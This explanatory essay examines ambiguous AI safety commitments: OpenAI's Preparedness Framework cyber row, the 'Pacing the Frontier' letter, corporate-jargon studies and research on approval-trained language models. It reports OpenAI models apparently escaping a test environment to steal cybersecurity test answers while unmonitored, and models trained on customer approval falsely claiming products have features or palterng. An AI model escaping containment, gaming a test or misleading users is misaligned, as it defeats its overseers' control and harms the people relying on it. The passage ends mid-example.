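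AI Lab Watch noticed the ambiguity about ten months before the dispute, before OpenAI had a reason to raise it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it summarized the cyber row as the strict rule but added "probably". A footnote explained that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". AI Lab Watch is a harsh critic of OpenAI and had no motive to invent an excuse for it, so Calvin, Adler and Zvi go too far when they call the text unambiguous.

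Even so, the strict rule fits the document better. In the safeguards column, OpenAI limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it could have added a condition about autonomy there too. Just before the table, OpenAI also described the table's contents as capability thresholds, associated risks, "and safeguards for those thresholds". On that description, reaching the threshold triggers the safeguards, and the risk column gives the reason for them.

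The appendix is even harder to reconcile with the lenient rule. It lists lack of autonomy as one way to meet the misalignment standard, with tests of long-range autonomy as suggested evidence. But cybersecurity is the only row in the main table that requires misalignment safeguards at the High level. If that requirement applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI could never meet it by showing that a model was not autonomous, and that part of the appendix would have almost no use.

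The framework's second table, on the Research Categories, is also relevant. In the row for long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that it would require a "misalignment" safeguards report for models with High or Critical capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories" (biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). Taken literally, this means every High model needs such a report, whether or not it is autonomous. GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed one even without its cyber skills, because OpenAI also treated it as High in biology.

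However, the literal reading may be too broad, because the second table is also ambiguous about scope. The instruction appears in the row for long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI may have meant it only for models that have both long-range autonomy and a High capability. AI Lab Watch suggested this reading in 2025, again with some doubt. It would also explain why the biology row of the main table does not require any misalignment safeguards.

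This milder reading of the second table also counts against the lenient rule. If an autonomous model with any High capability already needs a misalignment report, the cyber row would add little by requiring misalignment safeguards under the same condition. Under the strict rule, the row adds something important because it covers models with strong hacking skills whose autonomy nobody has established. People do repeat themselves in policy documents, so this argument is weaker than the one from the appendix.

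### What a clarification on release day can show

Suppose the guide in the first example arrives on a dry day without a coat, and the walkers complain. She says she meant that nobody needed a coat unless it rained. She may well be telling the truth, since people often write ambiguous sentences without noticing. But she would have reason to say the same if she had forgotten her coat, so her explanation does little to show which happened.

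OpenAI's note has the same weakness, because it appeared on the day of the release and favoured the reading under which OpenAI had done nothing wrong. The company would have been far more convincing if it had published its intended meaning in autumn 2025, when it was already monitoring models used internally and had not yet treated any model as High in cybersecurity.

The note is evidence against one kind of bad faith, deliberate concealment. OpenAI raised the problem in its own safety report and, in the same section, admitted that its monitoring was inadequate and that it had no robust test for autonomy. A company trying to conceal a breach would probably have left out at least one of these points. But the disclosure was hard to find. Gallagher points out that the system card's introduction refers to "activating the associated safeguards", while the admission comes on page 29.

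In April 2025 OpenAI stated that its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity, so the table's writers had little to gain from planting a loophole. A sentence that confused even attentive readers looks more like carelessness. By February 2026 the choice between the two rules affected a product launch. OpenAI could have applied the strict rule until it had revised the framework, but it chose not to. That decision is better evidence of how it treats its commitments than the original wording is.

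Internal records could settle what OpenAI originally meant. Drafts of the table might include the autonomy condition in the safeguards column, or a discussion of leaving it out. Plans from late 2025 might show whether staff expected to need a misalignment report for the first High cyber model. OpenAI says in the framework that it will document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions, so some of this evidence should exist, but none of it is public.

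OpenAI also has a procedure for changing the framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. OpenAI did not need that procedure if the note merely explained the old text, but should have followed it if the note replaced the strict rule with the lenient one. OpenAI was therefore deciding whether it had changed its own rule. The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but it has no equivalent rule for unclear safeguards. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model is released.

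### After the dispute

By July 2026 the excuse that OpenAI's models lacked autonomy had become hard to defend, because OpenAI was using a model internally that it had designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured. They paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. OpenAI warned that tests intended for models that work over shorter periods may miss such behaviour, which is a reason to distrust the proxies it had relied on in February.

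The same month, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had classed as High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable unreleased system. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that the models operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, recalled OpenAI's defence from February and asked "where are the safeguards now", arguing that the model behind this attack could plainly work alone for long periods.

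If Johnston is right about the autonomy, the strict and lenient rules give the same answer for these models. OpenAI might still be exempt, because both rules apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and it is not obvious that a security test counts as deployment. The attack doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an earlier model. But a model with strong hacking skills escaping its sandbox was the danger that OpenAI had described in the risk column. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

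On August 18 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. It also described new monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and uses about 20% more computation. Constantin reports that OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as Sol. "As capable as Sol" is somewhat open to interpretation, but the requirement depends only on capability, not on autonomy as well.

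OpenAI promised to make the disputed table's meaning more explicit, but ten months later, in early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a revised version. It was still applying the framework's thresholds on September 1, when *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI has also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that defines loss of control.

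No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the wording either. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a case about the Hugging Face attack, brought under unfair competition and public nuisance law.

OpenAI could correct the table by adding a few words to the disputed item. For the strict rule, it could add "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy". For the lenient rule, it could add "if the model also has long-range autonomy", but it would then have to say what happens when it cannot tell whether the model has that autonomy.

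## Slogans and unusual phrases: what "pace the frontier" meant

OpenAI's disputed table at least contained a condition and a requirement that readers could argue about. But a slogan is only a few words long, so it rarely includes who will act, how much they will do or when, and it often uses a metaphor instead of naming the action.

Short slogans can still be precise. "Votes for women" didn't specify who should act or when, but anyone could check whether a country's women could vote. Slogans about matters of degree are harder to check. In 1969, American commentators were debating what President Nixon meant by a "sufficiency" of arms. A reader of The New York Review of Books wrote in to report that David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, had said "it's a good word to use in a speech" and that beyond that it meant nothing.

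A phrase that people don't ordinarily use is even harder to interpret. If a coach tells a runner to pace herself, she knows not to start too fast, but "pace the track" has no settled meaning. She might walk up and down it, measure it in steps, or run at the front so that others can follow, and she may never notice that she chose between different meanings.

### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

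The signers wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

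The letter is a request, and its signers promised nothing themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but neither company promised to do anything in the statements that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic wrote "We support this petition", and OpenAI wrote that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government.

The government would also find it hard to clearly refuse or fulfil the request, because "support" has no stated amount or date. Either a sympathetic speech or a large new agency might count.

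### Three senses of "pace" and several frontiers

Dictionaries list three senses of "pace" with an object that could fit here: to set the speed for others, as the leading runner does in a race; to regulate a speed, as a pacemaker does for a heart; and to keep up with something. The other two senses, walking up and down a room and measuring a field in steps, make no sense here.

"Frontier" can mean a border, the edge of settled land, or the limit of what people know. In the AI industry it usually means the most capable models or the companies that build them. The signers wrote of "the frontier of automated AI development", which suggests AI that does AI research, but a few lines earlier they wrote of "frontier-wide progress", which sounds broader. The policy that "pace the frontier" calls for depends on which meanings of "pace" and "frontier" are combined.

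| Sense of "pace" | If the frontier is the most capable models | If the frontier is AI that does AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Set the speed | A government decides when companies may train stronger models | A government decides how much of the research AI may do |
| Regulate the speed | Companies proceed normally but wait when safety work falls behind | Companies stop using their newest models for research until safety work catches up |
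| Keep up with | Testers get enough staff and computing power to examine every new model | Regulators use AI to monitor the research that AI carries out |

If "the frontier" means the companies, "pace the frontier" could also refer to a rule that keeps any one of them from getting far ahead of the rest.

The reading in the bottom row of the table is close to how Washington already used the word. The Pentagon calls China a "pacing threat", which the Cobb County Courier's *US leaders view China as a ‘pacing threat’* (2025) explains as a rival against which a nation measures its strength. Carlson, Bouffard and Burke (2024) found that people used the phrase interchangeably with "pacing challenge" and without a clear definition. An official who knew that vocabulary and saw only the letter's title could take it as a call to keep up with the frontier, and so to spend more and move faster.

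The letter's text rules that out, because its signers wanted an option to "buy time" and complained of pressure not to slow down. "Pace" is therefore ambiguous on its own but much less so in context. Even in context, though, readers can't tell how much slower progress should be, or slower than what.

### How readers filled the gap

Within two days, journalists had interpreted the phrase in different ways. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* described the request fairly accurately. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the request for a way to slow AI down as a request for the slowdown itself. Washenko's headline for Engadget, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026), mentioned regulation instead of speed, while Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum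 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a framework for "throttling" AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signers had not called for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) called the letter "notably careful and slightly vague in its language".

The signers' views differed too. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate" (that of July 2026), so pacing would mean preventing a sudden acceleration. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that people may soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", and wanted to have that option ready. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, went further and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. John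 Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

These people may agree on what the letter requested but want the tools for different reasons. But someone who read only Ball's explanation and someone who read only Gao's would expect very different things to happen next.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a definition about a week after the letter appeared. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AIs "above a specified capability level". This is much better than the slogan, because readers can see that someone still has to choose the capability level, the jurisdiction and the delay.

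The group then proposed four policies that fit its definition:

- The government orders a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies must use a minimum share of their computing power to serve outside customers (perhaps 70%) and another share for safety research that they publish (perhaps 25%). That leaves about 5% for making models more capable.
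- Companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Companies must keep the risk they create below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors.

The first policy sets the rate of progress at zero, and Ball's version would let it rise above the rate of July 2026. The people who proposed these policies consider both to be pacing. The group also listed the choices any such policy requires, including what to measure, who enforces the rule, who audits the companies and what the auditors may see. Most of these correspond to parts of a complete pledge that "pace the frontier" leaves out.

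Critics often objected to a meaning they had supplied themselves. The AI Daily Brief summarised the early complaints as regulatory capture (companies shaping rules to suit themselves), virtue signalling, naivety about China, and an industry asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The last complaint assumes that the signers wanted the work to stop. Robert O'Callahan, a signer, responded to the charge of hidden motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He said he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and he believed every signer he knew was sincere. That is fair evidence about the people he knows, but their sincerity doesn't clarify what the phrase meant.

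Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of three AI companies that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", and he demanded that the companies pause immediately. He based this demand mainly on pledges the companies had made in earlier years. His description of the scientists' letter was only half right. A tool for pacing might well include a way to pause, but the signers had not asked anyone to use it.

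### Why a broad phrase may have been the right one

The best defence of the wording is that the signers asked for tools to be built and left their use to others. Ball did not know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow AI down, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wanted only to ensure that the option existed. Naming a precise rate of progress would have misrepresented the views of signers like these. Their uncertainty was honest, and the letter discloses it by saying that society "may" need to buy time.

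Broad wording also made it easier for people with different views to sign. Zvi, who supported the letter, thought "pace" was a strong choice because it avoided older terms such as "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and that "stop" would have lost many signatures. He may be right, though nobody tested a second version. Ball and Carroll both signed, which is some evidence for this. But one count that Zvi quotes found that only 1,095 of roughly 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, or about 4%, though senior staff signed at a higher rate.

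The unfamiliar phrase had an advantage because few people had already made up their minds about the word "pace", as many had about "pause" since the 2023 campaign for one. The disadvantage is that a new phrase needs explaining, and the signers left readers to work out most of what this one meant.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the drawbacks of the vague wording outweighed its benefits. He called "pace" a "weasel-word" but objected more strongly to "address emerging risks". He suspected that ordinary readers would think of models that sometimes break out of their test environments, while signers would mean machines that might replace humanity. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi agreed that the phrase was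 "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right choice. Scholars of organisations call such deliberate vagueness strategic ambiguity. Neither man said he had seen the drafting, so their shared view that the ambiguity was deliberate is an informed guess.

Drake Thomas, a signer who works at Anthropic, endorsed the letter as written but found the same passage "a little vague". In one paragraph, he listed what he would use the extra time for, including outside audits of AI companies and better methods for understanding what happens inside models. The organisers could have published a similar list as an example, without asking every signer to accept it.

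The defence has another limit. Different policies need different tools, so a government that agreed to build "the tools" would soon have to ask which kind of pacing they were for. An auditor who checks how a company divides its computing power needs access to its data centres. An assessor who estimates the chance of catastrophe needs to understand a company's models, plans and staff. The AI Futures Project also thought an international agreement would need stronger verification, such as hardware that monitors network traffic, while employee-level access for auditors should be enough inside the United States.

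### When the slogan became a policy

On September 12, less than seven weeks after the letter, Amodei (2026) made a stronger demand with the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The employees had asked for the ability to pace AI development, but Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, starting now. Anyone who defended the letter as only a request for tools could not defend this essay the same way.

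Amodei also defined the phrase, as building AI "at a balanced rate" that aims to make it safe while keeping its benefits and taking account of geopolitics. "Balanced" is vague, but he added, more usefully, that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This excludes a temporary pause, the first of the AI Futures Project's four policies. So by September, one careful definition of the phrase included a pause and another excluded it.

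Translators had to choose a meaning for "pace". The French journal Le Grand Continent published the essay under the headline *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). "Ralentir" means "slow down" and has none of the other senses of "pace". That was a reasonable reading of the essay, but it would have been a riskier translation of the letter.

Other readers asked who should do the pacing, since the phrase doesn't say. The day after the essay appeared, Hendrix (2026) published *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, David Sacks thought that the companies could slow down themselves without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of government approval. Karpf (2026), in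 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, took nearly the opposite view and looked to the state. He doubted that the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

A reader who dismissed the essay because its title was a slogan would have missed a commitment specific enough for Anthropic to break. Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed "unilaterally" to the first, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That commitment specifies an actor and an action, and outsiders could check it by asking the evaluators. The second step, coordination among companies on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", gives no figure and depends partly on governments.

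Karpf was not satisfied with the first step either. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that each of Amodei's proposals had "the vague shape of a good idea" but did not hold up under closer examination. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. His complaint is more about enforcement than wording, since a company can make a clear promise that nobody has the power to enforce. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added Amodei's proposed principles for legislation and a list of voluntary actions by Anthropic.

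### Experiments with empty business language

People may also be impressed by a phrase without giving it a definite meaning. Psychologists have tested this with meaningless sentences.

In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people randomly generated sentences that were grammatical but vacuous, along with tweets by the wellness author Deepak Chopra, and asked how profound they were. People who relied more on intuition and scored lower on tests of cognitive ability tended to find the sentences more profound. A later study, *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio, Trump and Conservatism*, used ten of the group's sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated these 2.66 on average and mundane sentences, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", 3.16. The two sets of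 ratings correlated at 0.52, so the scale may partly measure a habit of rating everything generously.

Shane Littrell, a researcher at Cornell University, adapted the method to business in 2026. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership skills* that he recruited a total of 1,018 working adults online in the United States and Canada for four studies. They rated the "business savvy" of various statements from 1 to 5. Littrell called the resulting measure the Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale.

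To produce the nonsense, Littrell took real quotations from executives at large companies, kept the grammar and swapped in random buzzwords. *Science Confirms What Large Corporate Survivors Already Knew* (Ivezic, 2026) quotes one result, which includes the words "we will actualize a renewed level of cradle-to-grave credentialing". This is phrased as a promise but contains no commitment that anyone could keep or break.

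The first study used ten generated statements and ten real quotations. According to Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful*, participants could not reliably tell whether six of the statements were generated or real, so Littrell excluded them from the analysis. That makes sense for building a scale, which needs items that separate nonsense from real speech. But the excluded items may be the most interesting ones for readers of company announcements, because they suggest that some executives' real statements sound no more meaningful than randomly generated ones.

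Most people were not very impressed by the nonsense. In the second study, 23% of participants thought it showed "a good amount" of business savvy and 3% "a great deal", according to QOSHE's *New Research* (2026). Those who rated it highly tended to score lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and open-minded thinking. In the third and fourth studies, they also did worse on a test of choosing the best response to workplace situations. Of the factors Littrell compared, including job satisfaction and trust in a supervisor, only receptivity to the nonsense significantly predicted worse answers. People who rated the nonsense highly were also more likely to find company mission statements inspiring.

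These are correlations, so they do not show that buzzwords make people decide badly. Littrell told Fortune (2026) that people with high scores are not necessarily bad at their jobs. He also warned against using the scale in hiring, and said it still needs testing against real job performance and in other cultures.

The studies show even less about AI announcements. Participants didn't read safety frameworks or open letters, or have to say what a company had promised. Littrell stressed that receptivity depends heavily on context, and that someone who laughs at New Age slogans may fall for business ones, so a result about office jargon may not carry over to AI policy. His definition also differs from Frankfurt's. *People Prone to Corporate Bullshit Tend to Make Worse Leaders*, by Stewart-Williams, reproduces the abstract, which defines corporate bullshit as a "semantically empty" style that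 misleads. Littrell says it can mislead whatever the speaker intended. A high score therefore reflects a reader's receptivity and is not evidence of a writer's motives.

In a more relevant experiment, researchers would give one group the July letter and another group the same letter with "slow" in place of "pace". They would then ask both groups what the government should do and what would count as having done it. If the answers varied more in the first group, the unusual verb would be at least part of the cause.

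Littrell does offer one test readers can already use, which is trying to paraphrase a message as a concrete claim. Nobody can do that with "cradle-to-grave credentialing". "Pace the frontier" has the opposite problem, because readers paraphrased it in many ways, from a complete pause to progress faster than today's.

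## What changes when a language model drafts the text

Littrell built his business nonsense from random buzzwords. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent business prose from a one-line request, and many companies now use them to draft or revise their announcements. Drafting this way could make pledges vaguer even if nobody at the company intends it.

### How common machine-assisted press releases are

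*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. It estimated how much of the text in a whole batch came from a model, not who wrote each release. The method works because people and models use some words at different rates. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of machine-written ones (these figures are invented). If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new batch, a model probably wrote about a fifth of them. The study compared many words at once, taking their human rates from text written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and their model rates from text the researchers generated with GPT-3.5.

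On Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, the estimate reached 24.3% of sentences in December 2023 and was 23.8% the following September. On PR Newswire, which generally serves larger companies, it was about 16% on both dates. When the researchers tested the method on mixtures of press releases with a known share of machine-written text, its estimates were 2 to 3 percentage points too high. But the method misses text that people have edited heavily, so the researchers suggest treating their figures as a lower bound. They could not tell whether adoption had levelled off by 2024 or whether newer models had become harder to detect.

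Adoption seems to have grown since. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that Pangram Labs found AI-generated text in 48% of releases on PR Newswire in June 2026, about double the rate a year earlier. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier study's 16%, because Pangram counts every release that contains some AI-generated text, while the earlier study counted sentences. Pangram also sells a detector, and Aerts was writing on its behalf. PR Newswire's own survey, *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025), relies on self-reports. Surveys and detectors are prone to different errors, though, so it is fairly safe to say that AI help is now common in public relations.

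These figures may not apply to AI companies, which publish many of their pledges on their own websites. Jake Wilczynski, OpenAI's head of communications for Asia-Pacific, told a conference in Singapore that he uses ChatGPT to write and edit. According to MARKETING-INTERACTIVE's *OpenAI’s APAC comms head on leveraging ChatGPT as a strategic partner*, he still writes press releases himself and tells his team "Do not just copy and paste the output". Anthropic's model wrote much of the company's blog Claude Explains under expert supervision. But Tom's Guide's *I just read Claude’s new blog* describes posts about technical topics and practical uses of AI, which are unlikely to contain safety pledges. Neither company appears to have said whether a model drafts its safety frameworks or policy announcements.

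### Why approval can reward smooth wording

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on people's opinions of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to get higher predicted scores. The chatbot therefore learns to produce answers that raters like, which may be false or unhelpful in ways the raters can't detect.

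A rater can judge the tone of an answer in seconds but may need an hour to check a technical claim. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF therefore rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". That is too strong, because raters mark down errors they notice, but the argument is more convincing for errors they have no way of noticing.

Approval training could also favour noncommittal wording. Someone may object to "we will finish by June" because June is too late or unrealistically soon, but few people will object to "we are moving quickly". *The Polite Liar* also holds that approval training penalises hedging, which seems to point the other way, but both effects can occur in one sentence. "We are firmly committed to robust safeguards" sounds confident and contains no hedge, yet it leaves almost every part of a pledge unspecified.

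### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit* (Kaiqu Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from Weixin Liang's) tested whether RLHF makes a model's claims less dependent on what the model treats as true. The paper quantifies Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to the truth.

The researchers first ask the model directly whether a statement is true and record the probability it gives to "yes". They call this probability, p, the model's belief. They then record what the model claims when it talks to a user, with y = 1 if it claims the statement is true and y = 0 if not. The Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two:

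BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claimed were true, μ₀ is the average for those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true.

Suppose a language model working as a shop assistant has to tell customers which of four televisions have a certain feature. The table shows the model's beliefs and four invented sets of answers.

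| Television | Belief that it has the feature | Honest | Reversed | Loosely related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 0.1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correlation | | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1 |

In the honest column, the average belief is 0.8 for the televisions with a "yes" and 0.2 for those with a "no". The standard deviation is 0.316 and half the answers are "yes", so r = (0.6 / 0.316) × 0.5, or about 0.95. The reversed answers are all lies, but they get the same low index because they still depend on the model's beliefs. Only the sign of the correlation distinguishes them from the honest ones. If the model answered "yes" all four times, the index would be undefined, which is a drawback in a measure of sales talk.

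### What training on approval did to a shop assistant

The main experiment used a similar shop. The model had private information about three products, and the customer asked for one with a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about it, which gave 3,600 scenarios. They tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

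When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed it had it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The index increased from 0.379 to 0.665, but the model's beliefs had not become much less accurate. On its project page, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) says the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth.

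They also had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, look for four kinds of bullshit in the answers:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent and persuasive text with no substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Paltering is misleading someone with a true statement, such as describing an investment fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risk.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "may help improve results in some cases".
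- Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence, such as that a drone service greatly reduces delivery times.

Only empty rhetoric and weasel words make a text vague, since paltering and unverified claims can both be exact. In the shop scenarios, paltering increased most after training, by 57.8%, and weasel words least, by 26.8%. Paltering also harmed customers' decisions the most, while weasel words and empty rhetoric did no measurable harm after training. Someone who checks an announcement only for vague wording could therefore miss a precise sentence that leaves out the important fact.

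In one of the shop conversations, a customer wanted a television with HDR, a display feature that the product information did not mention. Before training, the model recommended one television but warned that it was "not certain" the set had HDR. After training, it said that two of the televisions "can be equipped with HDR", a hedge that sounds like product information and no longer discloses the model's uncertainty.

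### The 2,400 scenarios

The researchers also built a wider test, BullshitEval, with 100 assistant roles such as car salesperson and financial adviser. Each role came in four versions, which mentioned the product's strengths, mentioned its weaknesses, left an important feature unspecified, or gave no background. In each version, users asked six kinds of question, including a request for a recommendation and a leading question that invited flattery, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. Llama-3-8b again produced more of all four kinds of bullshit after RLHF, but the increases were 10% or less. The much larger effect in the shop may partly reflect training that rewarded pleasing shoppers.

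The same test covered other models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, but without a before-and-after comparison. In the setup most relevant to company announcements, the model was told to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, which is roughly a press officer's position. Unverified claims then rose by about 26% for both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude also used 13.9% more weasel words.

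On a separate set of questions, weasel words appeared in 36% to 83% of answers about political opinions, depending on the model, but in only 18% to 33% of answers about statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The models evidently could take a position, and did so more often when it was uncontroversial. Some of the hedging on disputed questions may have been appropriate, and the label "weasel words" does not distinguish appropriate hedging from evasion.

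People found the label hard to apply too. Ten people judged each of 30 conversations, and their agreement was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The o3-mini judge matched the majority on weasel words 83% of the time, but most answers received that label, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. The counts of weasel words are therefore much less reliable than the finding that a model claimed a television had a feature it lacked.

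The paper's appendix also lists GPT-4o mini with a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but the researchers' formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation. All six pairs in the table have the same mismatch. A misplaced decimal point is the likely cause, because the mismatch disappears if each correlation is ten times smaller. The increase from 0.379 to 0.665 comes from a different test.

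The commercial models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released several generations of replacements. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, but researchers had prompted these models to be untruthful, and the paper defines bullshit more narrowly, with no hidden agenda. It does not show whether approval training still has the effect that Kaiqu Liang and colleagues found.

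One proposed remedy is to simulate what happens after an answer and show raters the outcome before they score it. For example, a shopper who gets a cheerful answer about a television will think less of that answer after learning that the television has no HDR. For a company's pledge, the rater could try to work out, on the day of the deadline, whether the company had kept it.

### What polishing can remove

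Many writers draft a text themselves and ask a model only to improve it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 and revised by the students after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

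The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes, which made the essays more similar in meaning. They increased adjectives by 57% to 90% and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students rarely changed either by more than 5%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by at least 31%. Losing pronouns could matter in a company announcement, because a pledge needs a "we" or a named team. But many of the pronouns in a student essay are probably "I", which a press release can do without.

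Claude Haiku changed a student's argument when instructed to correct only the grammar. The student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready". Haiku reversed the comparison, deleted "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A similar edit to a company's pledge would remove a hedge and add a condition that nobody at the company had chosen.

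In another part of the study, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no access to one. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, found that polishing removes some signals much more than others. They asked four small open models to polish messages while keeping their meaning, then measured what a reader could still infer. For every tenth of a message that a model rewrote, the reader lost 9.7% of the signal about how hostile the writer was, but less than 1% of the signal about topic or sentiment. Losses also varied by model. Qwen3-14B changed about 10% of the words and kept nearly everything,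 while Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% and kept only 42% of the hostility signal.

That is somewhat reassuring, but a pledge can lose its date and still have the same topic. In one of their examples, a writer complained that "some drunk moron will start another one soon". Llama's version, "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", removed the person responsible along with the insult.

### A constructed example

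The following pledge, its polished version and the company behind them are invented. The "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

> By March 31, 2027, our security team will require two employees to approve every download of the weights of any model at our High capability level. If the approval system is down, the head of security may approve downloads alone. Every quarter, an outside auditor will publish the number of unapproved downloads. Only the board may change this rule, and it will announce any change 30 days in advance.

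The company asks a model to make this shorter and more engaging:

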